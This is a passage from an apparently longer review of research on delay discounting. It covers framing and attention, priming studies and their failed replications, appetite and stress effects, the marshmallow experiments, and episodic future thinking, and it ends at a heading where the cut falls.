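The weights a and t differ from person to person, and the amount and the delay can start to count at different moments. Suppose the amount adds 0.02 per step and the delay subtracts 0.03, and the person waits if the total reaches 1 but takes the money now if it reaches −1. Without noise, the total falls by 0.01 per step and reaches −1 after 100 steps, or one second. If the amount starts to count 0.3 seconds before the delay, the total is already 0.6 when the delay starts to count, and it takes another 1.6 seconds to fall to −1. Random noise is then more likely to carry the total up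 to 1 first, so the person chooses to wait more often even though the weights haven't changed.

On average, the amount began to influence choices 0.16 seconds before the delay did in the first sample and 0.33 seconds before it did in the second. People with a larger head start for the amount were more patient, with correlations of about 0.5 in both samples. These correlations probably exaggerate the link, because Amasino and colleagues estimated both the head start and the discount rate from the same choices. Eye movements provide a separate check. People with a larger head start were more likely to look at an amount first, but the relationship was weak (rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.16).

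The weights people put on amount and delay were unrelated, so two people can be equally patient even if one cares a lot about both the money and the wait and the other cares little about either. Patient people also tended to decide faster, so in this task, at least, patience didn't come from slow and careful thought. They mostly compared the two amounts and took the larger, while less patient people looked more evenly at amounts and delays.

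These findings are correlational. As Amasino and colleagues point out, attention may shape what people prefer, or people may look first at what they already care about. The lags in Reeck and colleagues' experiment changed which facts people compared, not whether they saw the amount or the delay first. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the amounts or the delays first. Looking time is also not a simple measure of importance, since people look longer at payment times when they are written as dates, yet choose more patiently.

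### Brain scans of delay and speedup wording

In *Framing the Future First*, Reeck, Figner and colleagues (2021) scanned 20 people and got usable images from 19. Each person made about 128 choices between gift certificates, some worded as delays and others as speedups. The hippocampus, amygdala and insula were more active when the choices were worded as delays. The hippocampus is involved in remembering and imagining events, so people might have pictured the sooner reward more vividly when it was the default, which would fit query theory. The researchers also suggest that people may instead have had to work harder to imagine the later reward. The scans can't distinguish between these explanations.

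The brain activity also doesn't match the choices very well. Overall, the wording had no clear effect on what people chose. They were more patient with the speedup wording only when the sooner reward was available that day. No brain area showed a difference that depended on this timing, but with 19 people, the scans could easily have missed one. Still, the experiment shows only that wording changes brain activity. It doesn't show that this activity makes people more or less patient.

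### Imagination and willpower

In *Dissociable Contributions of Imagination and Willpower to the Malleability of Human Patience*, Jenkins and Hsu (2017) studied the explicit-zero wording, which they call a sequence because each option describes what happens on both dates. They proposed that people can become patient either by using willpower to override an impulse to take the sooner money or by imagining the consequences, which may weaken the impulse.

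The Association for Psychological Science's *Sequential Options Prompt Future Thinking, Boost Patience* describes an online experiment in which 203 people chose between $100 tomorrow and $120 in 30 days. Researchers randomly assigned them to see the options either in that form or with the zeros included, as "$100 tomorrow and $0 in 30 days" or "$0 tomorrow and $120 in 30 days." People who saw the zeros reported imagining the outcomes more, and their notes on what they were thinking contained more signs of imagination.

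Because the wording was randomly assigned, it must have caused the difference in reported imagination, but this doesn't show that imagination caused the patience. The explicit-zero wording mentions both dates in both options, which could lead people to write more about the future whether or not they picture it. One participant, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Imagination Can Restrain Impulsiveness*, expected the extra $20 to be "a nice surprise", which is a thought about the future but not a detailed scene.

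Jenkins and Hsu also analysed scans of 29 people making similar choices. With the explicit zeros, patience was more closely related to activity in areas associated with imagination than in areas associated with willpower. Activity in the imagination areas was also more closely correlated with activity in areas involved in judging value, but this was not true of the willpower areas.

This argument relies on reverse inference, which is inferring a mental process from an active brain area, and it has the same weakness as the scans of people reading dates. Medical Xpress' *Be more patient?* (2017), a University of California, Berkeley release, acknowledges that the scans depend on assumptions about what each area does, and gives this as the reason for combining several methods.

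Disrupting a brain area gives more direct evidence about what it does. If explicit zeros work without willpower, they should still make people more patient when a frontal area involved in self-control is disrupted. Ballard and colleagues tested this with the magnetic pulses they had used to study the magnitude effect. The explicit-zero effect did not differ between the pulses and sham stimulation, which supports Jenkins and Hsu. But the effect under the pulses did differ from the effect the same people had shown before the experiment. The effect dropped after the first session, which may explain why the two comparisons gave different results.

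## Priming experiments and attempts to repeat them

A prime is a picture, word or task that comes shortly before a choice and may influence it without being part of it. Framing experiments describe the same options differently to each group, whereas priming experiments ask every group the same question in the same words, such as whether they would like $30 tomorrow or $41 in 33 days. Just before answering, one group might look at photographs of unemployment lines and another at photographs of meadows. The photographs contain no information about the payments.

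The idea of priming comes from research on word recognition, in which people who have just read "spoon" recognise "fork" more quickly. Psychologists later proposed that words and pictures could trigger whole patterns of behaviour in a similar way, which they called social priming. In a well-known 1996 experiment, people walked more slowly after a task that reminded them of old age. Many such results have been hard to repeat, as Tunney and Raybould (2022) recount in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*.

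One reason priming results can fail to repeat is that researchers can analyse an experiment in many ways. Someone who runs five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold has a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the prime does nothing. Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2011 by deliberately producing an absurd finding, that people were almost a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after an instrumental track.

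### The original claims

Griskevicius, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *When the Economy Falters, Do People Spend or Save?*, showed 168 students and local residents eight images of either a recession or natural scenery. Participants then made 20 choices between a sum the next day and a larger sum in 33 days, expecting the experimenter to pay out one choice at random. On average, the images made no detectable difference. But recession images made people who grew up wealthier more patient and seemed to make those who grew up poorer less patient.

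The difference between these two effects was clear (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce one this large about once in 200 experiments). The drop in patience among people from poorer childhoods was less certain (p = 0.07). Griskevicius and colleagues based their prediction on life-history theory, a biological account in which taking rewards early is an advantage in harsh surroundings. They argue that a poor childhood prepares people to respond to hardship by taking rewards early. However, few of their participants had grown up poor, with only about 24 scoring below 4 on a nine-point scale of childhood wealth.

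Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, asked 60 students to write about their own death and 58 to write about a painful dental procedure. The students then chose between an imaginary $50 now and amounts from $50 to $100 in three months. On average, those who had written about death wanted $66.67 to wait, and the others wanted $72.84 (d = 0.49).

Kelley and Schmeichel set out two opposite predictions. Thoughts of death might make people favour immediate rewards, or they might make people think more abstractly and care more about the future. The result favoured the second prediction, but a theory could also have explained the opposite result.

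*You Are How You Eat* (Zhong and DeVoe, 2010) tested whether fast food makes people impatient. Fifty-eight students rated the look of four logos, which included either those of McDonald's and KFC or those of two cheap diners. They then chose between $3 today and amounts from $3.05 to $7 in a week. Among the 55 who answered consistently, those who had seen the fast-food logos wanted 17% interest for the week (about $3.56 in total), compared with 11% (about $3.35) for the others.

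The effect is fairly large (d of about 0.7), but the sample was so small that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.25. Students in the money experiment looked at the logos and judged them, so the result is not evidence that unseen images influence people. Zhong and DeVoe did flash logos too briefly for people to recognise, but only in a separate experiment on reading speed.

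Haipeng Chen, Sharon Ng and Akshay Rao made a similar claim about cultural identity in 2005. They studied people in Singapore who were familiar with both Western and Eastern culture, and reminded them of one or the other. Those reminded of Western culture put a higher value on getting a purchase quickly. But when the question was about a delay to an expected purchase, those reminded of Eastern culture were more impatient. The effect of the prime therefore seemed to depend on whether the question described a speedup or a delay, so a fair repeat has to use the same wording.

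### Thoughts of death

Tunney and Raybould found an error when they reanalysed Kelley and Schmeichel's data. The original article describes a scale on which 1 means no discounting and lower numbers mean more. The formula is

δ = (x₁/x₂)^(1/t)

In the formula δ = (x₁/x₂)^(1/t), x₁ is the amount now, x₂ is the later amount that seems equally good, and t is the delay in years, so δ is the share of a payment's value left after a year. Kelley and Schmeichel treated students who never chose to wait as valuing $105 in three months the same as $50 now. These students' δ should be (50/105)^4, or about 0.05, which is very steep discounting. In the published data it is 1.1, which would mean that waiting made the money more valuable.

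Dividing 105 by 50 and subtracting 1 gives 1.1, so this figure seems to be the extra share these students demanded. The averages in the article, 0.33 for death and 0.46 for dental pain, fit the same calculation. The article's scale therefore seems to be mislabelled, but when Tunney and Raybould recalculated the rates, students who had written about death still discounted less, and the effect was slightly larger (d = 0.58).

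Tunney and Raybould then repeated the experiment online in a preregistered study, using the original choices and the same instructions about death. They analysed answers from 189 people, more than the 160 they calculated they needed to detect the original effect. They found no significant difference between the groups, and the death group tended, if anything, to be less patient. A standard 27-question measure of discounting showed no difference either.

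Sonmez (2021), in *The effect of COVID-19-induced mortality salience on delay discounting*, found a significant effect in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2020, 167 Turkish students either read about the deadliness of the pandemic and then wrote about their own death, or read about the film industry and then wrote about film awards. On average, the death group wanted 342 lira in three months to give up 200 lira now, while the film group wanted 319 lira (d = 0.32).

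Changing the control topic may have affected the results. If picturing a painful dental procedure makes people impatient, the students in the original experiment who wrote about death would have looked patient by comparison. The pandemic text could also have reminded people that they might soon lose their income, which is a good reason to want money early.

A brain-imaging study, *Neural Representations of Death in the Cortical Midline Structures Promote Temporal Discounting*, found that people discounted more when thinking about their own death, especially if they imagined it vividly. But Zaleskiewicz and colleagues (2013), in *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety*, found that thoughts of death made saving more attractive. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report that reminders of death failed to produce their expected effects on other attitudes. Thoughts of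 death may affect patience in some circumstances, but researchers can't yet predict even whether they will increase or decrease it.

### Images of recession

Tunney and Raybould's test of the recession claim was less exact. They analysed answers from 238 people online, 123 of whom had seen images of recession and 115 images of abundance. They found no overall effect of the images. People who were currently worse off made more impatient choices, so the questionnaire could detect differences between people.

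The original claim, however, was that the effect depends on childhood wealth, and Tunney and Raybould do not report a direct test of this. Griskevicius and colleagues had used everyone's answers to estimate how the effect changed with childhood wealth. Tunney and Raybould instead compared people at the extremes of childhood wealth, which left only five people from poorer childhoods who had seen the recession images. Comparing the wealthier and poorer halves of the new sample is more informative. The table shows how often each group chose the later reward.

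| Childhood | Recession images | Abundance images |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthier half | 41.5% | 49.5% |
| Poorer half | 37.6% | 39.5% |

If the original account were right, recession images should have raised patience in the wealthier half and lowered it in the poorer half. Instead, patience was 8 percentage points lower in the wealthier half and 2 points lower in the poorer half. The 6-point difference between these effects is in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The published averages imply that this difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance, but an effect as strong as the original would probably have been detected.

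The experiment also differed from the original in several ways. Tunney and Raybould used different recession images and replaced the nature scenes with images of abundance, hoping to increase the contrast. If abundance itself changes patience, the two experiments made different comparisons. The money was imaginary, and participants took part online instead of in a laboratory. The questionnaire offered the sooner reward immediately, whereas everyone in the original experiment had to wait at least a day. Tunney and Raybould accept that this last change could matter.

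A closely related claim has been tested more often. In 2011 Griskevicius and other colleagues reported that a news article about violence and death made people who grew up poorer less patient. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (Pepper, Corby and colleagues, 2017) describes three attempts to repeat this in Britain, one with students and two online, using an article adapted for British readers. None of the three found that the article's effect depended on childhood wealth.

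The online setting alone is unlikely to explain why Tunney and Raybould found no effect of the death and recession primes, because in a third online experiment, with about 300 people, they closely reproduced a 2019 finding that picturing future events makes people more patient. But that procedure was much stronger. Participants chose events relevant to them and pictured one before every choice, whereas the recession images and the writing about death came only once, before all the choices.

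### Imagining a lost job

Some experiments describe hardship openly and ask people to respond to it. In *Stuck in Time*, Bickel, Wilson and colleagues (2016) recruited 599 people online and asked some of them to imagine that they had just been fired, would have to spend all their savings on moving in with a relative, and would have no income until they found another job. Others read about a transfer to another department with a 2% pay rise, or a promotion that doubled their pay. Everyone then chose between $500 now and $1,000 later as if the story were true.

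People who read about being fired had a discount rate about 3.6 times as high as those who read about the transfer. If someone would wait up to a year for the $1,000 at the transfer group's rate, they would wait a little over three months at the higher rate. Reading about the promotion did not significantly change the rate compared with reading about the transfer, although the article's abstract reports that it made people more patient.

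*Bleak Present, Bright Future* (Sze, Stein and colleagues, 2017) used the same stories about the firing and the transfer with 204 overweight or obese people. As before, those who read about the firing discounted later rewards more. Which story they read explained about 14% of the variation in patience.

The effect also appeared in an independent repeat of the job-loss experiment. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, most of which were not about patience. They registered every plan in advance and used 2.5 times the original number of participants. Only four of the 20 repeats gave significant results, including the job-loss experiment. In three of those four, participants made financial or consumer decisions under a stated financial constraint.

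These results are good evidence that people give different answers when they imagine being short of money, but weak evidence for unconscious influence. Someone with no income and no savings may need $500 for next month's rent, and being evicted could cost them more than the extra $500 they would get by waiting. Few lenders would lend to someone who has just lost their job, which weakens the usual argument for taking the larger payment, that a person can borrow in the meantime. The imagined situation therefore gives participants a reason to choose the earlier payment. Participants may also have answered as they thought a person in that position would, since the instructions told them to.

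Participants' other answers fit this explanation. In Bickel and colleagues' experiment, people who read about being fired were also more eager to postpone losses, as people short of cash should be. In Sze and colleagues' experiment, those who read the story said they would eat less fast food than the transfer group when it was free or very cheap. If the story had made them impulsive in general, they should have wanted more.

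However, need can't easily explain every result. Bickel and colleagues also asked whether people would rather have gained a smaller sum recently or a larger one longer ago, and readers of the job-loss story more often preferred the smaller, recent sum. They also describe a laboratory experiment by Haushofer, Schunk and Fehr in which some participants lost part of their earnings and ended up with the same amount as others who had been poor from the start. Those who had lost money discounted more.

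The loss may have upset participants, or they may have reacted to falling behind, since they also learned how their earnings ranked. Sze and colleagues found that the job-loss story worsened people's mood. Under either explanation, participants responded to a loss they knew about rather than a cue they didn't notice.

### Effects that depend on the person or the setting

A prime might work only on certain people. Tunney and Raybould cite research in which words such as "diet" improved the food choices of people who already wanted to be thinner. An average over everyone could hide an effect like this, and Griskevicius and colleagues had a theory about which people to look at.

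Almost any sample can be divided in some way that produces a difference. In Pepper and colleagues' three experiments, the only consistent trend was that the article about death affected men and women differently, which was not the pattern they had set out to test. Theories can also be too flexible. Tunney and Raybould point out that if people who grew up poor became more patient after seeing a recession, someone could say that hardship had taught them to save. Researchers therefore have to specify the subgroup, how to measure it and the direction of the effect before they see the data.

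Testing a subgroup claim also takes many more people than testing an average effect. Suppose half of a sample grew up poor and half grew up wealthy. The estimated difference between a prime's effects on the two halves has twice the standard error of its estimated average effect on everyone, so measuring the difference as precisely takes four times as many people. About 128 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d = 0.5, but detecting a difference of 0.5 between the effects on the two halves would take about 512.

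Planning a study around the published effect is risky too, because small studies usually reach significance only when they find a large effect, and journals prefer significant results. The rule that O'Donnell and colleagues used would require 295 people for the death experiment, 420 for the recession experiment and 145 for the fast-food one. Tunney and Raybould's samples of 189 and 238 fall short of this, so they don't rule out smaller effects.

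Sonmez suggests that the results may have been opposite because death seemed remote to the American students but close to people living through a pandemic. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to think about dying in old age or dying soon. But someone who expects to die soon has less reason to wait for money, so the experiment would also have to separate the effect of thinking about death from the effect of expecting to die sooner.

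A fair test of the recession claim would return to the nature scenes and the original choices between a reward tomorrow and one 33 days later, with real payment. Researchers would recruit enough people who grew up poor and report how the effect of the images changed with childhood wealth, whatever the result.

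## Experiments with temptation, appetite and arousal

Researchers show people pictures of a recession to try to change what those people think about. The smell of baking can change people's thoughts and also make them hungry. Hunger is a visceral state, a bodily or emotional drive, as are thirst, sexual desire, pain, anger and drug craving. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) sets out a theory of how such states affect decisions, including choices between sooner and later rewards.

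Visceral states are usually unpleasant, and they make people want particular things more. Loewenstein argues that people handle mild states fairly well, for example by eating when they are hungry. As a state gets stronger, though, it affects behaviour more than the person thinks it should. A slightly sleepy person may reasonably leave work early, but a very sleepy driver can fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

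Strong states also narrow a person's attention to the present. Let v(meal, hunger, delay) be the value now of a meal that arrives after a delay, given how hungry the person will be when eating it. Suppose someone who is mildly hungry finds a small meal now as good as a large one tomorrow:

v(small, mild, 0) = v(large, mild, 1 day)

If the same person is very hungry today and expects to be just as hungry tomorrow, the theory predicts that the small meal wins:

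v(small, strong, 0) > v(large, strong, 1 day)

The preference changes because people give more weight to the hunger they feel now than to the hunger they expect. The greater value of food to hungry people can't explain the change by itself, because hunger is equally strong on both days.

A hungry person should therefore be less patient about food available now. But Loewenstein expected hunger not to change choices about money, as long as the money couldn't buy food. He also thought a hungry person might choose between food tomorrow and food the day after as anyone else would.

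The hyperbolic formula includes only the amount, the delay and the discount rate, so it can't explain why a biscuit shop pipes the smell of baking into a shopping mall. Loewenstein argues that a short delay makes people impatient only if it stirs an appetite, which the sight, smell or taste of the reward can also do. This would help explain why present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards.

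The theory also holds that people underestimate how strongly visceral states affect them when they are not in one. Loewenstein cites a 1984 study in which most expectant mothers said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, but most changed their minds once labour began. If steep discounting of short delays were the cause, some should have changed their minds as labour approached, but none did. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so experience didn't seem to help much.

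### Treats in view and out of sight

Frederick and colleagues describe two nineteenth-century views of why people find it hard to wait. The economist William Stanley Jevons held that people put off a pleasure only if they enjoy looking forward to it enough, so picturing the later reward should help. Nassau Senior thought self-denial was painful in itself, so waiting should be hardest when the desired object is right in front of the person.

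Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, expected the first view to be right. They tested 32 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. Each child said whether they preferred two biscuits or five pretzels. To get the preferred treat, the child had to wait alone until the experimenter came back. The child could call him back at any time by eating a small piece of pretzel, but would then get only the other treat. Otherwise, he returned after 15 minutes, though the children didn't know how long the wait would be.

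Mischel and Ebbesen randomly assigned eight children to each of four groups, which differed in the treats left on the table.

| Treats in view | Average wait | Children who waited 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.29 minutes | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 1.03 minutes | 0 of 8 |
| Preferred treat only | 4.87 minutes | 2 of 8 |
| Other treat only | 5.72 minutes | 2 of 8 |

Seeing the treats made waiting harder, as Senior's view predicts. In a repeat with 24 children, who rang a bell instead of eating a pretzel, the average wait was 8.9 minutes with no treats in view and 3.09 minutes with both in view. The effect size (d) fell from about 2.0 to 1.1, which is still very large. Mischel and Ebbesen had predicted the opposite result, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced it.

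They also considered demand characteristics. A child left with only one treat might take it as a hint to wait if it was the preferred treat, or to stop if it was the other. Yet these two groups waited about equally long. Loewenstein uses the same comparison to support his theory, since the sight of either treat should make a child hungry. But with only eight children in each group, the results are compatible with a true difference of six minutes in either direction, so they provide little support for either argument.

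These waiting times are not discount rates, because calculating a discount rate requires a known delay and the children didn't know how long they would have to wait. They also had to keep deciding whether to go on waiting, whereas an adult filling in a choice list decides once. The experiments therefore show what helps people stick to a decision to wait, which may differ from what leads them to choose waiting.

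### Fun thoughts, sad thoughts and thoughts of food

Many of the children who waited longest seemed to avoid thinking about the treats. They covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one fell asleep. Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss ran three experiments at the same nursery school to test whether distraction explained the longer waits (*Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, 1972). The treats were now a marshmallow and a pretzel, and the maximum wait was again 15 minutes.

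In the first experiment, both treats stayed in view. One group of ten children could play with a toy spring while they waited, another was told they could think about anything fun, and a third got no distraction. In the third experiment, with 16 children, the experimenter hid the treats under a cake tin beneath the table. The results table shows the average waits.

| Treats | Distraction or instruction | Average wait |
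|---|---|---|
| In view | None | Under 1 minute |
| In view | Toy | 8.59 minutes |
| In view | Think about fun things | 12.12 minutes |
| Hidden | None | 12.86 minutes |
| Hidden | Think about fun things | 14.48 minutes |
| Hidden | Think about the treats | 0.78 minutes |

When the treats were in view, a pleasant distraction helped children wait almost as long as hiding them did. But hiding the treats didn't help when the experimenter told children to think about them. None of these eight children waited more than two minutes, while five of the eight children in the other two groups waited the full 15.

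Two further groups had the toy or the fun thoughts but no treat to wait for, and every child in them called the experimenter back before the 15 minutes were up, so the distractions were not simply so enjoyable that children forgot to ring the bell. The content of the thoughts also mattered. In the second experiment, again with both treats in view, children who thought about fun things waited 13.33 minutes on average. Children told to think about the treats, or about sad things such as falling and getting a bloody knee, gave up much sooner.

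Mischel and colleagues explain this by frustration. Waiting is more unpleasant for children when they think about something they want but can't have, or about something sad. Another possible explanation is that children took the instructions as a hint to eat, because the experimenter mentioned the marshmallow and pretzel several times just before leaving. But this can't easily explain the 1970 results, because those children heard the same instructions whether or not they could see the treats.

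### Marshmallows as clouds

Thinking about a treat doesn't always shorten the time a child will wait for it. In 1973 Walter Mischel and Bert Moore showed children slides while they waited for treats, and those who saw pictures of the treats waited longer than those who saw pictures of other things. Loewenstein suggests that a photograph reminds a child what the wait is for without making the child hungrier.

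Pretending can have a similar effect. In 1976 Moore, Mischel and Antonette Zeiss asked some children to imagine that the treats in front of them were only pictures, and these children waited almost 18 minutes on average. Children who imagined real treats waited less than six. (The longest possible wait was more than 15 minutes in this experiment and the next.)

In 1975 Mischel and Nancy Baker had some children think about how the treats they were waiting for taste, such as how sweet and chewy marshmallows are or how salty and crunchy pretzels are. These children waited less than six minutes on average. Others thought about what the treats look like, picturing marshmallows as white clouds and pretzels as little logs, and they waited more than 13 minutes. Imagining eating the treats seems to have shortened the first group's wait. Attention to the treats can't explain the difference, because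 both groups were thinking about the treats they were waiting for.

Another group thought about the taste of treats they were not waiting for, and these children waited almost 17 minutes. The imagined treat seems to have been a good distraction from the real one. Their long wait also suggests that thinking about one food does not make children impatient for all food.

Distraction may also explain some of the results with pictures. In *Television commercials as a symbolic representation of reward*, preschool children waited for food with or without advertisements to watch. Children who saw food advertisements waited much longer than those who saw none, but so did children who saw toy advertisements. The researchers concluded that both kinds helped because they were fun. Mischel and Moore's experiment is better evidence that a picture of the reward can help, because the comparison group also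 had slides to look at.

*A Hot/Cool-System Analysis of Delay of Gratification* (Metcalfe and Mischel, 1999) explains these findings with two mental systems. The "hot" system is fast and emotional and responds automatically to tempting things. The "cool" system is slower and handles knowledge, plans and reflection. Both can represent the same marshmallow, but thinking about its taste activates the hot system and the urge to ring the bell, while thinking about its shape keeps activity mostly within the cool system.

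This account organises the results well, but Metcalfe and Mischel acknowledge that they made their "predictions" years after the experiments. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call a thought hot because it shortened the wait and then use its heat to explain the shorter wait. They could avoid this by measuring appetite separately, for example by asking other children how hungry each thought makes them.

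Whether waiting predicts later success is a separate question. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* found a link between waiting and achievement at age 15, but it was half as strong as in the original studies and shrank by two-thirds when the researchers accounted for other differences between the children.

### Attractive faces, sexual cues and the smell of food

In Mischel's experiments, children saw or imagined the same kinds of food they could eat. Other researchers have tested whether an appetite for one thing makes people impatient about another, usually money.

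In 2004, Margo Wilson and Martin Daly had students choose between sooner and later sums of money before and after looking at photographs of the opposite sex. Men discounted later rewards more after seeing attractive women, but not after seeing unattractive ones. Women's discounting did not rise significantly after they saw photographs of men.

Bram Van den Bergh, Siegfried Dewitte and Luk Warlop reported in 2008 that sexual cues, such as a video of women in bikinis, made men less patient about money. The effect extended to other rewards and was stronger in men who were more sensitive to rewards in general. Xiuping Li reported the same year that cues such as the smell of food made people less patient in decisions unrelated to food.

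These findings conflict with Loewenstein's prediction that appetites don't affect choices about money. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the brain uses the same circuits for many kinds of reward, so a cue that makes people want one reward can make them want others. But Loewenstein's prediction applied only when the money couldn't buy what the person craved. A man who has just looked at attractive women may want money now because he could spend it on a date.

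A third explanation is that arousal makes the wait seem longer. In 2013 B. Kyu Kim and Gal Zauberman replicated the original finding that sexual cues make people less patient about money, and reported that the cues also made future delays feel longer. If this explanation is right, arousal should make people less patient about any delayed reward, including rewards unrelated to the appetite aroused.

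The evidence for a difference between men and women is weaker than it looks, because it rests on separate results for each sex rather than a direct test of the difference. Wilson and Daly also showed some students photographs of cars, which produced yet another pattern. With this many comparisons, some of the results could be due to chance.

### Acute stress

Stress is also a form of arousal, and researchers have studied its effect on choices about money more often. Metcalfe and Mischel propose that high stress strengthens the hot system and weakens the cool one, which should make temptation harder to resist. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 people. Participants either put a hand in very cold water or gave a speech or did mental arithmetic in front of judges. Within two hours of the stressful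 task, they chose between sooner and later sums of money.

On average, stress made people less patient by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 less patient to 0.20 more patient, so this result alone doesn't rule out a medium-sized effect. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. In an experiment with 278 people in Kenya, stress made participants more likely to choose the earlier payment, while in a Canadian experiment with only 14 people, participants chose it less often under stress.

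A single Chinese study of 60 people, who had put a hand in cold water, was an outlier. Without it, the average effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.17 less patient to 0.11 more patient. This is much better evidence that any typical effect is small. The estimated effect was largest in experiments that used cold water, and larger with real money than with imagined money. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Chinese study, which used both cold water and real money, may account for much of both.

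A 2014 meta-analysis found a moderate to large link between stress and discounting. But most of its 16 studies did not compare people under experimental stress with an unstressed control group, and some used questionnaires about stress in people's lives. People with stressful lives may also have less money or education, either of which could explain why they discount more.

An average near zero could also result from opposing effects that cancel out. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dose of the stress hormone cortisol made people less patient. They also cite one that linked greater patience to a drug that boosts noradrenaline, which the body also releases under stress. Noradrenaline acts faster than cortisol, so the effect of stress might depend on how soon afterwards people choose.

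### Does arousal affect choices about money?

The stress experiments count against the idea that any strong arousal makes people impatient about money, but they provide much less evidence about appetites. A person with a hand in icy water wants to take it out, and neither $20 today nor $40 next month would help with that. On Loewenstein's theory, stress should therefore have little effect on these choices. Forbes and colleagues suggest that stress might have more effect if it were related to the reward, but they found no studies that would let them test this.

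Other research also suggests that appetites are fairly specific. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) reviews extensive evidence that a cue linked to a reward increases effort to get that same reward. For example, a smoker who always has a cigarette after dinner may want one at the sight of an empty plate. This evidence makes a strong effect of bikinis or biscuits on choices about money more surprising, though it doesn't rule out cues affecting other rewards.

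The early results on faces and food may also be exaggerated. Several stress studies reported clear effects that shrank to almost nothing in the pooled data, and small priming studies have often failed to replicate. But Kim and Zauberman's results make it harder to dismiss the effect of sexual cues as a chance finding.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by exposing hungry people to either the smell of baking or plain air. They could then offer them choices about food, cash they could spend at once, or money that would reach their bank accounts only the next day. If appetite affects only choices about things that can satisfy it, the smell should make people less patient about food and perhaps cash, but not about the bank transfer. If appetite makes people want rewards in general or makes time feel longer, the smell should affect all three kinds of choice.

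## Experiments in which people imagine their own future

Imagining an event in one's own future usually makes people more patient, even about money that has nothing to do with the event, whereas tempting sights and smells can make people less patient, at least about the thing that tempts them. Psychologists use the term episodic future thinking for imagining in detail a specific event that one might personally experience. A woman does this when she pictures herself at a friend's wedding in June, sitting beside her brother as it starts to rain, but not when she merely knows that the friend is getting married then, which is general knowledge about the future.

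### How the experiments work

*Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Participants pick a pleasant and realistic event for each of several future times, such as three months or a year ahead. They answer questions about who will be there, what they will see and hear, and how they will feel. They describe each event in the present tense, starting with a short tag such as "In 1 year, I am exploring a new city with friends". The researchers show the tag or the full description, or play a recording of it, as a cue while participants choose between money sooner and money later. Control participants often do the same with events from the recent past.

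Ballance, Tuen and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining emotional events benefits future-oriented decisions*, had students list five events that might happen to them in the next four months. Suppose one student lists a concert by her favourite musician. The computer shows her this event and asks her to imagine it as vividly as she can, for as long as she likes. She then chooses between $34 now and $50 in six weeks, and rates how vivid, pleasant and personally relevant the imagined concert was. She makes 27 such choices, imagining and rating one of her five events each time.

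If her daily discount rate is normally 0.015, the $50 is worth about $31 to her today under the hyperbolic formula, so she would take the $34. If imagining the concert lowers her rate to 0.010, the $50 is worth about $35 and she waits. The concert doesn't change either payment, and students were told that their choices didn't need to relate to the event.

### The first experiments

Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting through an enhancement of prefrontal-mediotemporal interactions*, scanned people's brains while they chose between sooner and later rewards. Some choices came with a cue for a real event in the participant's life, and others had no cue. People discounted later rewards less when they saw the cues, and the change was larger in people who had more spontaneous imagery. A second experiment replicated the effect and ruled out the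 possibility that the cues worked only by making people think of a date, which by itself makes people more patient.

In 2011 Roland Benoit, Sam Gilbert and Paul Burgess had people imagine spending the delayed money. This also made them more patient, especially those who usually thought less about the future consequences of their actions, though the sample was small. Picturing how they will spend the money may help people see what it is worth to them. Any effect in the other experiment, where people pictured an unrelated event, must have a different explanation.

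### How large is the effect?

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, pooled 174 effects from 48 articles with 3,882 participants. The average effect, measured as Hedges' g (d corrected for small samples), was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.55. The effect was similar for choices about money (0.46) and health (0.39).

Publication bias may have inflated this estimate. Rösch and colleagues used two tests to check whether small studies reported larger effects, and one showed this pattern. They also searched for unpublished experiments, which supplied 16% of the effects. These effects averaged 0.31, compared with 0.46 for published ones, but there were too few of them to tell whether their average differed from 0.46 or from zero.

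One correction for publication bias gave an estimate of 0.43. Another, which estimated that 13 studies were missing, reduced the average to 0.30 (interval 0.17 to 0.43). The true average is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.45. Rösch and colleagues knew of no large, preregistered replications, but Tunney and Raybould have since reproduced the effect online with about 300 people.

The effect varies widely between experiments, even after allowing for chance. The published variances imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the true effects are normally distributed, about one in seven is zero or negative. Brown and Stein describe two experiments with smokers that found no significant reduction in discounting, and a study in which a week of daily practice did not reduce it either.

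Rösch and colleagues compared different kinds of study to find out what matters, as the table shows.

| Kind of study | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Positive events | 0.52 |
| Positive to neutral events | 0.44 |
| Neutral events | 0.18 |
| Negative events | −0.18 |
| Events related to the later reward | 0.71 |
| Other future events | 0.39 |
| Control group thought about the future in general terms | 0.55 |
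| Control group imagined or recalled past or present events | 0.43 |

The effect was also larger in groups that tend to be impulsive, such as smokers and people with obesity (0.60), than in other people (0.37). These comparisons are only suggestive, because studies that used positive events may also have differed from those that used negative events in their tasks or participants. Experiments that vary one feature at a time give better evidence.

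### Pleasant and unpleasant events

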